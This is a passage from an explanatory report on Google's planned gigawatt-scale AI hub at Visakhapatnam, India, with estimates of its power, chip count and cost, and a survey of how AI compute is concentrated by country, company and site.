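# AI Data Centres and National AI Capacity: Compute Concentration, Control and the Google Hub in India

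## What is a gigawatt AI data centre, and what is Google building in Visakhapatnam?

An AI data centre is a building or campus that houses the specialised chips companies use to train and run artificial-intelligence models, and the equipment that powers and cools them. The industry measures these sites by the electricity they can draw, because power limits how many chips a site can run. The unit is the megawatt (MW) or, for the largest sites, the gigawatt (GW), which is 1,000 MW. One gigawatt would power around a million American homes, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the construction of these sites through satellite images and permits.

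Google is building a site of about that size around Visakhapatnam (Vizag), a port city in Andhra Pradesh on India's east coast. The company announced the project in October 2025 with a budget of about $15 billion for 2026 to 2030, broke ground on 28 April 2026 and expects to open the first phase in 2028. Mongabay India's *India bets on data centres even as water energy use concerns mount* (2026) puts India's entire data-centre capacity at about 1.5 GW in 2025, up from about 375 MW in 2020. Once complete, Google's project would add roughly two-thirds to the 2025 figure.

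### Inside the building

Accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic that AI models need, do most of the computing in an AI data centre. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known, and Google designs its own, called tensor processing units (TPUs). Accelerators depend on the ordinary processors, memory and network cards that share their servers, and the servers are stacked in racks. A rack of Nvidia's Blackwell generation holds 72 GPUs and, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shows off Rubin Ultra with 600,000-Watt Kyber racks and infrastructure*, draws up to about 120 kilowatts. Fast links within and between racks let thousands of accelerators work together on one calculation. The largest configuration in *Ironwood*, Google's presentation of its seventh TPU generation, joins 9,216 chips.

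Almost all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat. Air or liquid carries the heat off the chips, and equipment on the roof or beside the building then sheds it, either by evaporating water in cooling towers or by driving air over closed pipes with large fans. Google chose air cooling for Visakhapatnam because its own assessment "pointed to pressure on the local watershed", as Alexander Smith, who heads the company's infrastructure and energy work in the Asia-Pacific region, told the news agency AFP in an interview that ran as The New Indian Express' *Power, water, jobs* (2026). (The term describes how heat leaves the site. Google's Ironwood chips are liquid-cooled, so if it installs them or similar ones, liquid will still circulate inside.)

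Electricity arrives at high voltage, a substation steps it down, and rows of diesel generators stand by in case the grid fails.

Accelerators do two kinds of work. The first, training, produces a model. The chips process a very large body of text, images or other data in batches, measure how far the model's output falls from the target, and slightly adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, after each batch. All the chips work on the same parameters, so they have to keep exchanging their adjustments. A large training run can take months. Engineers measure its size by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication.

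Inference is the use of the finished model. A user sends a question, the parameters stay fixed, and a comparatively small group of chips computes the answer. A provider with many users runs many copies of the model in parallel. Users notice delay, and distance adds to it, which is one reason to place chips near them.

The same hardware can both train models and serve them. Google's *3 things to know about Ironwood, our latest TPU* describes the chip as "purpose-built for the age of inference" but also claims a more than fourfold gain per chip for both training and inference. So nobody can tell from the chips in a building whether its owner will train models there or only serve them.

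### Three measures of size

IT power is what the computing equipment can draw at full load: accelerators, servers, storage and network switches. Facility power is what the whole site can draw, with cooling, lighting and the losses in power conversion on top. The ratio between the two is the peak power usage effectiveness, or peak PUE:

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers (the few companies, such as Google and Amazon, that own data centres on a global scale) and 1.4 for everyone else, unless there is evidence for another value. Companies usually publish a PUE averaged over a year, which is lower than the peak because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Google's average for 2025 was 1.09. Sharad Agarwal, chief executive of the Indian data-centre company Sify, told Mongabay India that PUE in India used to be closer to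 2 and is now heading towards 1.3.

Power is only a rough guide to computing, because newer chips do more with each watt. Epoch AI therefore converts every stock of accelerators into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a GPU that Nvidia launched in 2022) with the same peak speed. The sum is simple:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × peak operations per second of each chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

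The divisor is the H100's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, the number format that most of the largest training runs use, as far as Epoch AI knows. Nvidia's data sheet lists twice that figure because it assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips zeros and that those runs don't use. The unit measures only peak arithmetic speed, so two sites with the same count can perform quite differently if one has slower memory, a weaker network, or chips that are idle half the day.

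### Hosting, control, access and development

National AI capacity is a country's ability to develop, adapt and run AI systems. Chips located in the country are one input, along with skilled people, data, capital and energy. A country that asks for more of these chips might want any of four things. Hosting means that the chips are inside its borders. Control is the power to decide what runs on them, who may use them and when they are shut down. Access means that the country's people can get computing time on terms they can afford and rely on. Development means that those people use that time to build or adapt AI systems.

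Hosting compute, having access to it and having the skills to train models with it do not always go together. A start-up in Hyderabad that rents accelerators in Oregon has access to compute that India does not host. A campus in Andhra Pradesh could be used to answer queries from Jakarta, so India would host a great deal of compute without Indians getting any particular use of it. A university with plenty of machine time may still train nothing of note if it cannot hire people with the right skills.

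Arguments for data centres often shift from one of the four to another. Agarwal told Mongabay India that the country should keep its data at home and have its own large language models (the kind of AI model behind chatbots), and that this "requires us to have data centres within our boundaries". This argument moves from development to hosting. Local data centres may well help, and a law that keeps certain data in the country would make them necessary for some uses. But a developer can train a model on rented machines abroad, and a foreign company's data centre in India does not by itself produce an Indian model. Lais Martins, a Brazilian journalist who covers the industry, asked in comments to the same outlet whether these data centres make the countries that host them more sovereign.

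### The hub at Visakhapatnam

Google calls the project an AI hub, and the data centre is only part of it. According to the company's October 2025 announcement, *Our First AI Hub in India, Powered by a $15 Billion Investment*, the hub combines "gigawatt-scale compute capacity" with new energy sources, a wider fibre-optic network and a gateway for subsea cables.

The data centre will be spread across three campuses. One is at Tarluvada, a village about 30 kilometres from the city, another is shared by Adavivaram and Mudasarlova in the same district, and the third is at Rambilli in the neighbouring district of Anakapalli. The state first allotted 480 acres and later raised this to 601.4, according to The News Minute's *Vizag Google Adani AI data centre*. Most reports use the 601-acre figure, which is now slightly out of date. After a field survey, the state cut the Rambilli plot from 174.8 acres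 to 159.8, reducing the total to about 586, and in August 2026 it approved the lease of another 5.84 acres at Adavivaram and Mudasarlova, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AP Government Okays Lease of Land in Vizag*.

At least three groups of companies are involved in the site, and Google does not hold the land. Its Indian subsidiary, Raiden Infotech India, made the proposal to the state and named "notified partners" from two Indian conglomerates, Adani and Bharti Airtel (News Arena India, 2025). The state then allotted the plots to three companies that Adani Infra wholly owns. According to Deccan Herald's report on the groundbreaking, AdaniConneX, a data-centre venture of the Adani Group, and Nxtra, Airtel's data-centre subsidiary, lead the construction of the buildings and connecting infrastructure, and Google will install and run its AI systems in the buildings.

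Three subsea cables will come ashore in Visakhapatnam at a landing station that Airtel is to build. *Google begins work on $15 bn AI hub in Vizag*, by Jacob in the Business Standard, reports the routes that India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, gave at the ceremony. One cable will run to Australia and across the Pacific to the American west coast, one to West Asia and on through Europe to the United States, and one around the Cape of Good Hope. India's existing landings are at Mumbai and Chennai, so the new ones add a separate route into the country. Good links also let chips serve distant users, so a campus in Visakhapatnam can work for users in Sydney, and Indian users can draw on chips elsewhere.

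The planned opening date has slipped slightly. In early October 2025, the plan was to open in July 2028. At the groundbreaking, the state's chief minister, N. Chandrababu Naidu, said he expected to inaugurate the hub by September 2028. By October 2026, AdaniConneX's target for the first phase was December 2028, according to Mint's *Google, AdaniConneX's data centres to use air cooling*. Smith told Business Standard in August 2026 that Google aims to have every phase, and so the full gigawatt, running within five years, which would mean by 2031. This report relies on a Japanese summary of that interview by Deshmukh (2026), *Google、ヴィシャーカーパトナムに1GWのAIハブ*. The large American sites that Epoch AI tracked in 2025 took between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to a full gigawatt of facility power, based partly on the companies' own projections, so the Indian schedule is slow by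 comparison.

At the start of December 2026, the hub was under construction and not yet running any AI workloads. Jacob, in *Google deepens Andhra AI push with hardware assembly, energy projects*, still called it "planned" on 1 December.

Parts of the project have moved beyond announcement. The state has land sale agreements with the Adani companies and amended two of them in August 2026, partly to let the companies borrow abroad. The state's environmental authority cleared the Tarluvada and Rambilli campuses on 18 April 2026. According to Power Line's *Google secures discom licence for Vizag data centre hub* (2026), the state cabinet has also "reportedly" approved a licence that would let Google buy and distribute the site's electricity itself, the first such licence for a private company in Andhra Pradesh.

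The rest is still only planned, including the gigawatt of capacity and the $15 billion, which is to be spent over five years. On 1 December, Google and the state announced further plans for a plant in the city to assemble complete racks of accelerators, a logistics hub, and battery storage for the local grid. Google has committed to pay for the hub's dedicated transmission lines, but they are not yet working.

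### How $6 billion became $15 billion

Three different sums have circulated for what appears to be the same 1 GW project. The lowest dates from July 2025, when two Andhra Pradesh government sources told Reuters that Google would spend $6 billion on a 1 GW data centre and its power supply, including $2 billion for renewable energy, leaving $4 billion for the data centre. Deccan Herald carried the story under the headline *Google to invest $6 billion in data centre in Andhra Pradesh*. Google did not immediately respond to it.

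On 8 October 2025 the state's investment board approved the project at 87,520 crore rupees (a crore is ten million), or about $10 billion according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google Gets Andhra Nod for $10 Billion Vizag Data Center Cluster*. Six days later Google announced $15 billion. Naidu said that Google had raised its investment from $10 billion to $15 billion, according to The Week's *Google’s Raiden Infotech to get Rs 22 000 cr as incentives* (2025).

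It is unclear what the extra $5 billion pays for. Outlook Business' *Google to Invest $10 Bn in Building 1 GW Data-Centre Cluster* reported that the $10 billion plan already included three subsea cables and their landing stations, so the cables do not explain the increase. The state's order, which the press covered the day after Google's announcement, kept the older sum of 87,520 crore rupees for "more than 1000 MW". Perhaps the state counts only the investment that earns its incentives while Google also counts energy and fibre, but this is a guess. The sum rose two and a half times in under three months while the headline capacity stayed at one gigawatt, so the dollar figure is a poor guide to how much computing the hub will hold.

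### Which gigawatt, and how many chips?

Google has not said whether its gigawatt refers to IT power or facility power, and it told AFP that it does not disclose power capacity for individual sites. Its phrase "gigawatt-scale compute capacity" sounds like IT power. However, the Press Trust of India, in a report carried by The Week, took the figure to mean 1,000 MW of electricity consumption at full operation, which is facility power.

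Official documents suggest a larger project. Filings with the state put the electricity requirement of the three campuses at 2,091 MW: 465 MW at Adavivaram, 929 MW at Tarluvada and 697 MW at Rambilli. In April 2026, The News Minute found a combined requirement of 1,626 MW in the environmental clearances for Tarluvada and Rambilli, which is the sum of the earlier figures for those two sites. It also found that each of the two proposals describes its own 1 GW data centre.

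Cooling cannot explain a two-to-one ratio at a company that averages 1.09. The applicants may have asked for duplicate grid connections, so that one failed line does not stop the site, or for room to expand. The clearances also list more than 350 diesel generators totalling about 971.5 MW. Developers often size backup to carry the full load, which would put these two campuses nearer to 1 GW than to 1.6 GW. The generators are weak evidence, however, because Epoch AI warns that the largest AI sites increasingly install much less backup than their full load. The most cautious reading seems to be 1 GW of facility power, with an option for more.

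Outsiders will soon be able to check the site's IT power using satellite images. Epoch AI estimates a site's IT power from the number and size of the fans on its cooling units, which an air-cooled campus has to place outdoors. It reckons that 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

On the cautious reading, 1,000 MW of facility power can run roughly 600,000 H100s. Dividing 1,000 MW by an overhead ratio of 1.2 leaves about 833 MW for IT equipment. An H100 draws about 1.4 kW, including its share of the server's power, and 833,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW gives 595,000 chips.

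That count is towards the upper end. Epoch AI adds 14% to the power of the AI servers to cover a site's other IT equipment, which lowers the count to about 520,000. Air cooling also tends to need a higher ratio of total power to IT power than evaporative cooling. At a ratio of 1.4 instead of 1.2, the IT share would fall to 714 MW and the count, without the 14% allowance, to 510,000.

But nobody will fill a building with H100s in 2028. Google does not publish the power draw of its Ironwood chip, but it has said that 9,216 of them need nearly 10 MW. The chip analysts at XPU.pub inferred from this that each chip draws about 1 kW. It is unclear whether the 10 MW includes the servers and network. If it does, each chip accounts for about 1.1 kW, and 833 MW would run about 768,000 of them. If it covers only the chips, Epoch AI's usual allowance for everything around the chip, a factor of 1.74, raises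 the draw to about 1.9 kW per chip and reduces the number to about 441,000.

An Nvidia Blackwell GPU's share of its 120 kW rack is about 1.7 kW. For Rubin, Nvidia's next generation, *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*, by the server maker 2CRSi, gives roughly 24 kW for a server with eight GPUs, or 3 kW per GPU.

| Accelerator | Power per chip | Chips that 833 MW can run |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100, with its share of the server | 1.4 kW | 595,000 |
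| Nvidia Blackwell, with its share of the rack | 1.7 kW | 500,000 |
| Nvidia Rubin, with its share of the server | 3.0 kW | 278,000 |
| Google Ironwood, if 10 MW covers the whole system | 1.1 kW | 768,000 |
| Google Ironwood, if 10 MW covers the chips alone | 1.9 kW | 441,000 |

Total computing can grow from one chip generation to the next even if the number of chips falls. Google says the system of 9,216 Ironwoods performs 42.5 exaflops (42.5 × 10¹⁸ operations per second). That is 4.6 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for each chip, or 2.3 H100-equivalents. A gigawatt site full of Ironwoods would therefore hold between about 1.0 and 1.8 million H100-equivalents, compared with 600,000 or fewer if filled with H100s. Google will probably have newer chips to install by 2028, so even the upper figure may be too low for a full site. However, the budget may not cover a full site in Visakhapatnam, so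 the figure may also be too high there.

### What $15 billion can buy

Epoch AI's cost model estimates that a fully equipped AI data centre costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for buildings, land and utility works. Its November 2025 estimate was $44 billion. At $38 billion per gigawatt, the 833 MW of IT power in the worked example would cost nearly $32 billion, about $22 billion for computing equipment and $10 billion for construction. Epoch AI's rule of thumb for a gigawatt of facility power is $30 billion. Google's budget is half that amount and also has to cover cables and energy projects.

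The early figure of four billion dollars, from July 2025, looks low because at American prices it would not have paid for the buildings of a gigawatt site, let alone the chips.

How much capacity $15 billion buys depends on who pays for what, which the announcements do not specify. If Google paid for everything at Epoch AI's prices and spent nothing on cables or energy, it could complete and equip about 395 MW of IT power, a little under half of the 833 MW. If it first put up the buildings and power supply for the whole gigawatt, it would have $5 billion left, enough to fill less than a quarter of the buildings with equipment. Google could equip the most capacity if the Adani and Airtel companies financed the buildings and charged it rent. It could then put all $15 billion into hardware and fill about 577 MW, or roughly 70%. The clause that lets the Adani companies borrow abroad suggests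 that they, at least, will bear some of the cost.

The hub may cost less than the model implies, because the model describes an American site full of Nvidia systems. Google designs its own chips and does not pay Nvidia's margin on them, and land and labour are likely to be cheaper in Andhra Pradesh. But for $15 billion to cover a full gigawatt of facility power, the cost per watt would have to be less than half of Epoch AI's figure. Buildings and land are the smaller part of the bill, so most of the saving would have to come from the chips, and it is hard to judge from outside how much Google saves on those. A simpler explanation is that the $15 billion was perhaps never meant to equip the whole site. If the last phases open in 2031, some of their equipment may fall outside a budget that ends in 2030.

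The spending also continues after the first purchase. In a separate model, Epoch AI estimated that owning and running a gigawatt of IT power costs about $8.5 billion a year, so $15 billion would cover less than two years. Electricity accounts for only about $0.6 billion of the yearly cost, based on the model's inputs of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour and equipment running at 71% of full load. Most of the rest is the cost of servers, which age quickly. If the equipment lasts three years, the yearly cost rises to about $13 billion, and if it lasts seven, it falls to about $7 billion. The buildings, substations and cables will outlast the first set of chips by many years, and whoever runs the site will have to decide every few years whether to buy another set.

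## How concentrated is AI compute, by country, company and site?

AI compute is very concentrated by country and company, but much less so by site. The United States hosts roughly three-quarters of the world's total, and five American companies own about 70%, but the largest single site held only about 3% in early 2026. These figures are all estimates, because nobody publishes a full count of the world's accelerators. Each research group bases its estimates on something it can observe from outside, such as cloud catalogues, company announcements, power capacity, customs records or chip sales.

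### By country

*Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024), an early attempt to map AI compute, counted cloud regions. A cloud region is a cluster of linked data centres in one area that a provider offers to customers as a single location. The paper listed every region that six large providers (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) offered in October 2023, 187 regions in 39 countries, and recorded which of five Nvidia GPUs customers could rent in each. It also drew on interviews with ten people from government policy, research and the cloud companies.

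They then sorted countries by the best chip on offer. The "Compute North", which was the United States, China and 15 other countries, had the A100 or the H100, then Nvidia's two most recent flagships and the ones best suited to training. The "Compute South" was 13 countries that had only the V100, a 2017 chip that is slow for training but still adequate for much inference. All remaining countries were the "Compute Desert", including nine that had cloud regions but no GPUs in them. India was only just in the Compute North, since three of its nine cloud regions offered GPUs and only one of those offered A100s.

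The census counted GPU regions without measuring how many chips each one had. A region with a handful of A100s counted the same as one with many thousands, because cloud companies keep the quantities secret and none of the ten interviewees would give a number. The census also left out Google's TPUs, other companies' in-house chips, and clusters that companies do not rent to the public. China had 27 GPU regions and the United States had 22, but eight of the nine regions with H100s were in the United States, and the ninth was in the Netherlands. The census is now mainly of historical interest, and repeating it under the same rules would miss a campus in Visakhapatnam that ran only on TPUs.

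*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 systems found through company announcements, existing rankings and web searches. Each system had to be on one campus, contain chips suited to AI training, and reach at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time. In March 2025 the United States had about 75% of their combined performance and China about 15%. In H100-equivalents, the American systems totalled 850,000, the Chinese systems 110,000 and the European Union's systems 50,000.

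The American lead over China is five to one in the percentages but nearly eight to one in H100-equivalents. The two figures differ because the percentages compare speeds in 16-bit arithmetic, while H100-equivalents use the fastest number format each chip supports, down to 8-bit. An H100 is twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit, so a chip without an 8-bit mode counts for half as much in H100-equivalents as it does in the 16-bit comparison. Many of the Chinese systems presumably use such chips.

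A bigger problem is that the dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, by Pilz and colleagues' own estimate. It includes less than 4% of Google's TPUs and about 2% of the chips that Nvidia designed for China to comply with American export controls, which bar the sale of advanced chips there. With so little coverage, one system can change the totals substantially. Colossus, the 200,000-GPU site that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, accounted for nearly a quarter of the American total. In H100-equivalents, it was larger than all the Chinese systems in the dataset combined.

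Low coverage does not distort the shares if it is equally low everywhere. Pilz and colleagues could check this for China by comparing their data with an estimate of the country's total computing performance by IDC, a market-research firm. Their dataset contained 10–20% of IDC's total in each year from 2020 to 2024, which matches their coverage worldwide. This is fairly reassuring, but they found no reliable total for any other country. China's share in their data also rose from about 20% in 2019 to 40% at the start of 2022 and then fell to 15%, and they are unsure whether the peak was real. The Federal Reserve (2026) reuses Epoch AI's data on such clusters in a note and treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds.

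A more recent estimate measures AI compute by electrical capacity. Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026), in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, built an inventory of 9,946 data centres and tried to identify which ones do AI work. They identified 13.8 GW of AI-oriented capacity in 2024, of which 9.2 GW (67%) was in the United States. For 2030 they project 48.5 GW, with 35.3 GW (73%) in the United States, 2.5 GW in China and 1.4 GW in the United Kingdom. Texas alone would have 12.1 GW.

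The difficult step was deciding what counts as AI-oriented. Xie and colleagues had direct public evidence of AI hardware or workloads for only 181 of the 451 candidates they examined. They trained a statistical model on these cases to recognise other AI sites from features such as dense racks and liquid cooling. They classify data centres with neither direct evidence nor these features as "unresolved" rather than AI-free. Sites that mix AI with ordinary cloud computing can count in full. The total therefore includes some capacity that does no AI work and misses some that does.

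The American share is 67% in one study and 75% in the other partly because the studies have different dates and each group found different sites. Measuring by power instead of speed also lowers the American share, because it gives more weight to old, inefficient chips and the United States had the newest ones. It is hard to say how much each difference contributes. The 2030 projection is also limited because it relies on plans that companies have made public. The Federal Reserve left China out of its own chart of planned clusters because it had too little information on Chinese projects. China's projected share of only 5% in 2030 may therefore reflect secrecy as much as slow construction.

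The newest estimate by country comes from a tool that Epoch AI released in October 2026, which uses customs records and data on domestic chip production to work out where chips end up. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. These seem the best figures to use at present, since they also cover chips in unreported data centres.

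Its obvious weakness is smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all compute in the country.

| Source | What it counts | Date | United States | China |
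|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lehdonvirta and colleagues | Cloud regions with GPUs | October 2023 | 22% | 27% |
| Pilz and colleagues | 16-bit speed of known AI supercomputers | March 2025 | 75% | 15% |
| Epoch AI | Compute delivered since 2022 | October 2026 | 72% | 10% |
| Xie and colleagues | Power of AI-oriented data centres | 2030 (projected) | 73% | 5% |

The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. But that figure covers data centres of every kind, and most may have few or no accelerators.

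### Why the United States has so much of it

Export controls explain why no Chinese cloud region offered an H100 in 2023, but not why Latin America's five GPU regions had nothing newer than the V100. Lehdonvirta and colleagues drew two other explanations from their interviews, and these lead to different predictions.

One possible reason for the gap is slow diffusion. Nvidia is an American company with its strongest distribution network at home, so new chips might go to American data centres first and reach other countries later. If this is the main reason, the gap should close over time.

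The other explanation is path dependence. The first large group of companies to train big models was American, so cloud providers put their most powerful clusters in the United States. When demand grew elsewhere, developers could send their training jobs to those clusters with little loss of performance, and providers had no strong reason to duplicate them abroad. One interviewee said that very few cloud customers do groundbreaking AI development, so it makes sense to keep the capacity for it in a few places. If this explanation is right, the concentration could last a long time.

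Inference is less concentrated because users notice delay and moving data costs money. This would explain why the V100, which was good enough for running models, was spread more evenly around the world than the A100. Some training also stays local for legal or political reasons. One interviewee mentioned European organisations that need to train large models on data that cannot leave Europe.

Pilz and colleagues explain the United States' lead in AI compute by something close to path dependence. Companies' share of AI supercomputer performance rose from about 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, as commercial AI machines displaced those built for public science. Countries with a strong tradition of public supercomputing, such as Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, lost ground to the United States, where the companies were based. Amazon, Microsoft and Google already had 68% of the world cloud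 market in 2019, and American companies had trained 18 of the 25 largest AI models on record by March 2025.

Path dependence looks like a better explanation so far than slow diffusion. If slow diffusion were the main cause, the American share should have started to fall by now, but none of the later estimates suggests that it has, and the share is projected to rise by 2030. This evidence is imperfect, because the estimates use different methods and the 2030 projection is biased towards countries where companies announce their plans early.

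### By company

Researchers know more about who buys AI chips than about where the chips go, because the large buyers and sellers report to investors. Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It estimates how many chips Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon have supplied, then divides them among owners using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports about large purchases.

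Google owns the most AI compute, with about 5 million H100-equivalents or a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). TPUs account for almost 4 million of these, with a likely range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. Google's compute is also among the hardest to find in location data, because the Oxford census left out TPUs and Pilz and colleagues found hardly any.

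These figures show who owns the chips, not who uses them or where they are. When an AI developer rents chips, Epoch AI counts them under the cloud company that owns them. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gets most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a company that specialises in renting out GPUs. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, mainly uses Amazon's and Google's chips. Neither developer owns more than a small part of the compute it uses. Google divides its own chips among its AI laboratory, products such as search and advertising, and cloud customers, but it is unclear which gets the most. Hyperscalers may also rent chips. Meta, for example, has signed cloud deals with Google and CoreWeave.

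Location doesn't enter into the ownership figures either. Google's chips in Visakhapatnam would count towards Google's share, and therefore towards that of the five hyperscalers. They would add nothing to the share of Indian companies, although a count by location would credit them to India. It is a coincidence that 72% of compute went to the United States and that five American companies own 71%. Those companies have many chips abroad, and other companies also own chips in the United States. (Which country's law applies to an American company's chips abroad is a separate question.)

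China's share of AI compute depends heavily on these definitions. Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's total by Epoch AI's count, which excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. That is about 1 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. Adding the median smuggling estimate of 660,000 would raise the Chinese share to about 8%, and adding the upper estimate of 1.6 million would raise it to about 13%. Smuggling could therefore account for most or all of the difference between the 5% that Chinese companies own and the 10% that ended up in China.

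The unit matters just as much. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share in the same ownership data at about 11% when compute is measured in gigawatts instead of H100-equivalents. The likely reason for the difference is that Chinese companies' chips do less work per watt.

### By site

In November 2026 the largest AI data centre that Epoch AI tracked was Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses. It had about 1,037 MW of IT power. Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI (the company formerly called xAI), had about 946 MW, and Stargate Abilene in Texas, which Oracle owns and OpenAI uses, had about 824 MW. These figures, from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), are for capacity already in operation. Several sites will become much larger:

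| Site | IT power when complete | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | 2,263 MW | 2028 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,925 MW | 2028 |
| OpenAI Stargate New Mexico | 1,750 MW | 2028 |
| Meta Hyperion | 1,632 MW | 2028 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,531 MW | 2027 |

The order of the top three sites is uncertain. Epoch AI's 80% margin of error is a factor of 1.4, which gives New Carlisle a range of about 740 to 1,450 MW and Abilene about 590 to 1,150 MW, so either could be larger.

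The ranking of sites also depends on whether they are measured by power or computing speed. Colossus 2 is the largest site in the world by computing speed, although New Carlisle has more power. In its mid-2026 data, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July, compared with about 820,000 at New Carlisle.

The record for AI compute at a single site rose from about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, at a Google site in Papillion, Nebraska, to about 760,000 by late May 2026, at Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio. Epoch AI fitted an exponential trend to the successive records and found that they doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. The trend is based on only about ten data points, each with some error in both size and date. When Epoch AI randomly varied the data 1,000 times to allow for this, most of the results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold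 a year.

The record doubles only every ten months when measured in power, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Power grows more slowly than compute because newer chips are more efficient. Epoch AI doesn't expect any site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. After that, a campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, and Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana could each reach about 3.5 million H100-equivalents or more around the turn of the year.

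The evidence that compute is becoming more concentrated by site is weak. World AI compute has also grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI. If this rate and the growth rate for the largest site are both right, the largest site's share of the total has stayed about the same. New Carlisle, the largest site in March 2026, had about 690,000 H100-equivalents, and chipmakers had sold about 20.2 million by the end of 2025. If new chips take about three months to install, New Carlisle had 3.4% of the world's stock.

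Xie and colleagues expect AI compute to be more concentrated by 2030, with the four largest campuses holding 10.1 GW, or 21% of the world's AI-oriented capacity, an average of about 5% each. Only one of the four, Meta's Hyperion, is among the five largest planned sites in Epoch AI's ranking. Stargate Abilene is also in Epoch AI's data, but its planned size puts it below the top five. Project Matador in Texas and Wildcat Ridge in Pennsylvania may be missing from the top five because Epoch AI includes a planned site only if construction has started and completion seems reasonably likely. The 21% is probably best read as the share these campuses will hold if the most ambitious plans succeed.

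All five sites in the table above are American, partly because Epoch AI has concentrated on the United States, where most of the capacity is. Its dataset covered an estimated 26% of world compute in March 2026 and 44% in September. It has probably missed few sites of record size, but it could have missed a large one abroad.

The sites Epoch AI has found in China are much smaller. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, and Alibaba's campus at Zhangbei had about 130,000 H100-equivalents in early 2026. A campus at Nusajaya in Malaysia had more than twice as much as Zhangbei. The largest project outside the United States in the dataset is Stargate UAE, which the Emirati company G42 owns and OpenAI plans to use. The dataset shows it reaching about 2 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2028.

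### What share would the Visakhapatnam hub have?

How large the hub looks depends almost entirely on the total it is compared with. Jeet Adani, a director of the Adani Group's digital business, said at the groundbreaking in April 2026 that India had about 1.3 GW of data-centre capacity, according to Babushahi's *AI may be written in code, but it runs on electricity* (2026). The hub's 1 GW equals about 77% of that figure, or two-thirds of the 1.5 GW that Mongabay India gives for 2025.

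A third figure, from the property consultancy Knight Frank, covers only capacity that customers can lease, measured as IT power. The seven cities in its *India Data Centre Market Update* add up to about 1.62 GW at the end of 2025, almost half of it in Mumbai. The hub's gigawatt is probably facility power, which would leave about 833 MW for IT equipment, or about 51% of Knight Frank's total.

None of these percentages is the finished hub's share of Indian capacity. If India had 1.3 GW and built nothing else, the finished hub would make up 1 GW of 2.3 GW, or 43%. The real share will be lower because other companies are building too. The denominators also include data centres used for non-AI work, such as storing bank records, streaming films and hosting websites. The hub would very likely be larger than all of India's current AI capacity.

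The hub's one gigawatt is about 2% of the 48.5 GW of AI-oriented capacity that Xie and colleagues project worldwide for 2030, whether or not their total already includes the hub. This share is not comparable with the 77%, because the projection covers only AI-oriented sites and includes some that have not been built. Google expects to complete the hub only by 2031, so less than the full gigawatt may be running in 2030.

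The same projection allows a fairer comparison for India. The United Kingdom is third with 1.4 GW, so India must have less. A full gigawatt in Visakhapatnam would therefore equal more than 70% of the AI-oriented capacity that Xie and colleagues expect in India in 2030. Its closeness to the 77% from Jeet Adani's figure is a coincidence.

Measured in chips, a gigawatt site full of Google's Ironwood TPUs would hold between 1.0 and 1.8 million H100-equivalents, or 5–9% of all the AI compute chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. If the world's stock grew 3.3-fold in 2026, as it has in recent years, the site's share would fall to 1.5–2.7% by the end of that year, two years before the hub's first phase is due to open. Google can offset some of this decline by installing newer chips, but a site's share of today's compute is still a poor guide to how much it will matter in 2031.

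With 833 MW of IT power, the hub would have roughly matched Stargate Abilene, which was in third place in November 2026. It would have a little over a third of the power planned for Fairwater Wisconsin. But Epoch AI ranks individual buildings and campuses, and the hub consists of three separate campuses. If they split the IT power in the same proportions as in the state's electricity filings, the largest, Tarluvada, would have about 370 MW and would not come near the top of the list.

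## Does it matter whether the capacity stands at one site or at many?

Splitting capacity across sites hardly matters for running finished models, but it has mattered a great deal for training large ones, because the chips exchange data constantly and links between sites are usually far slower than links inside them. That obstacle is shrinking. Google has trained Gemini models across several buildings, and a company that pays for enough optical fibre can probably link sites hundreds of kilometres apart with little loss of speed. Newer methods need far less fibre, but the published tests have only covered models much smaller than the largest ones.

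### Why large training runs have favoured one site

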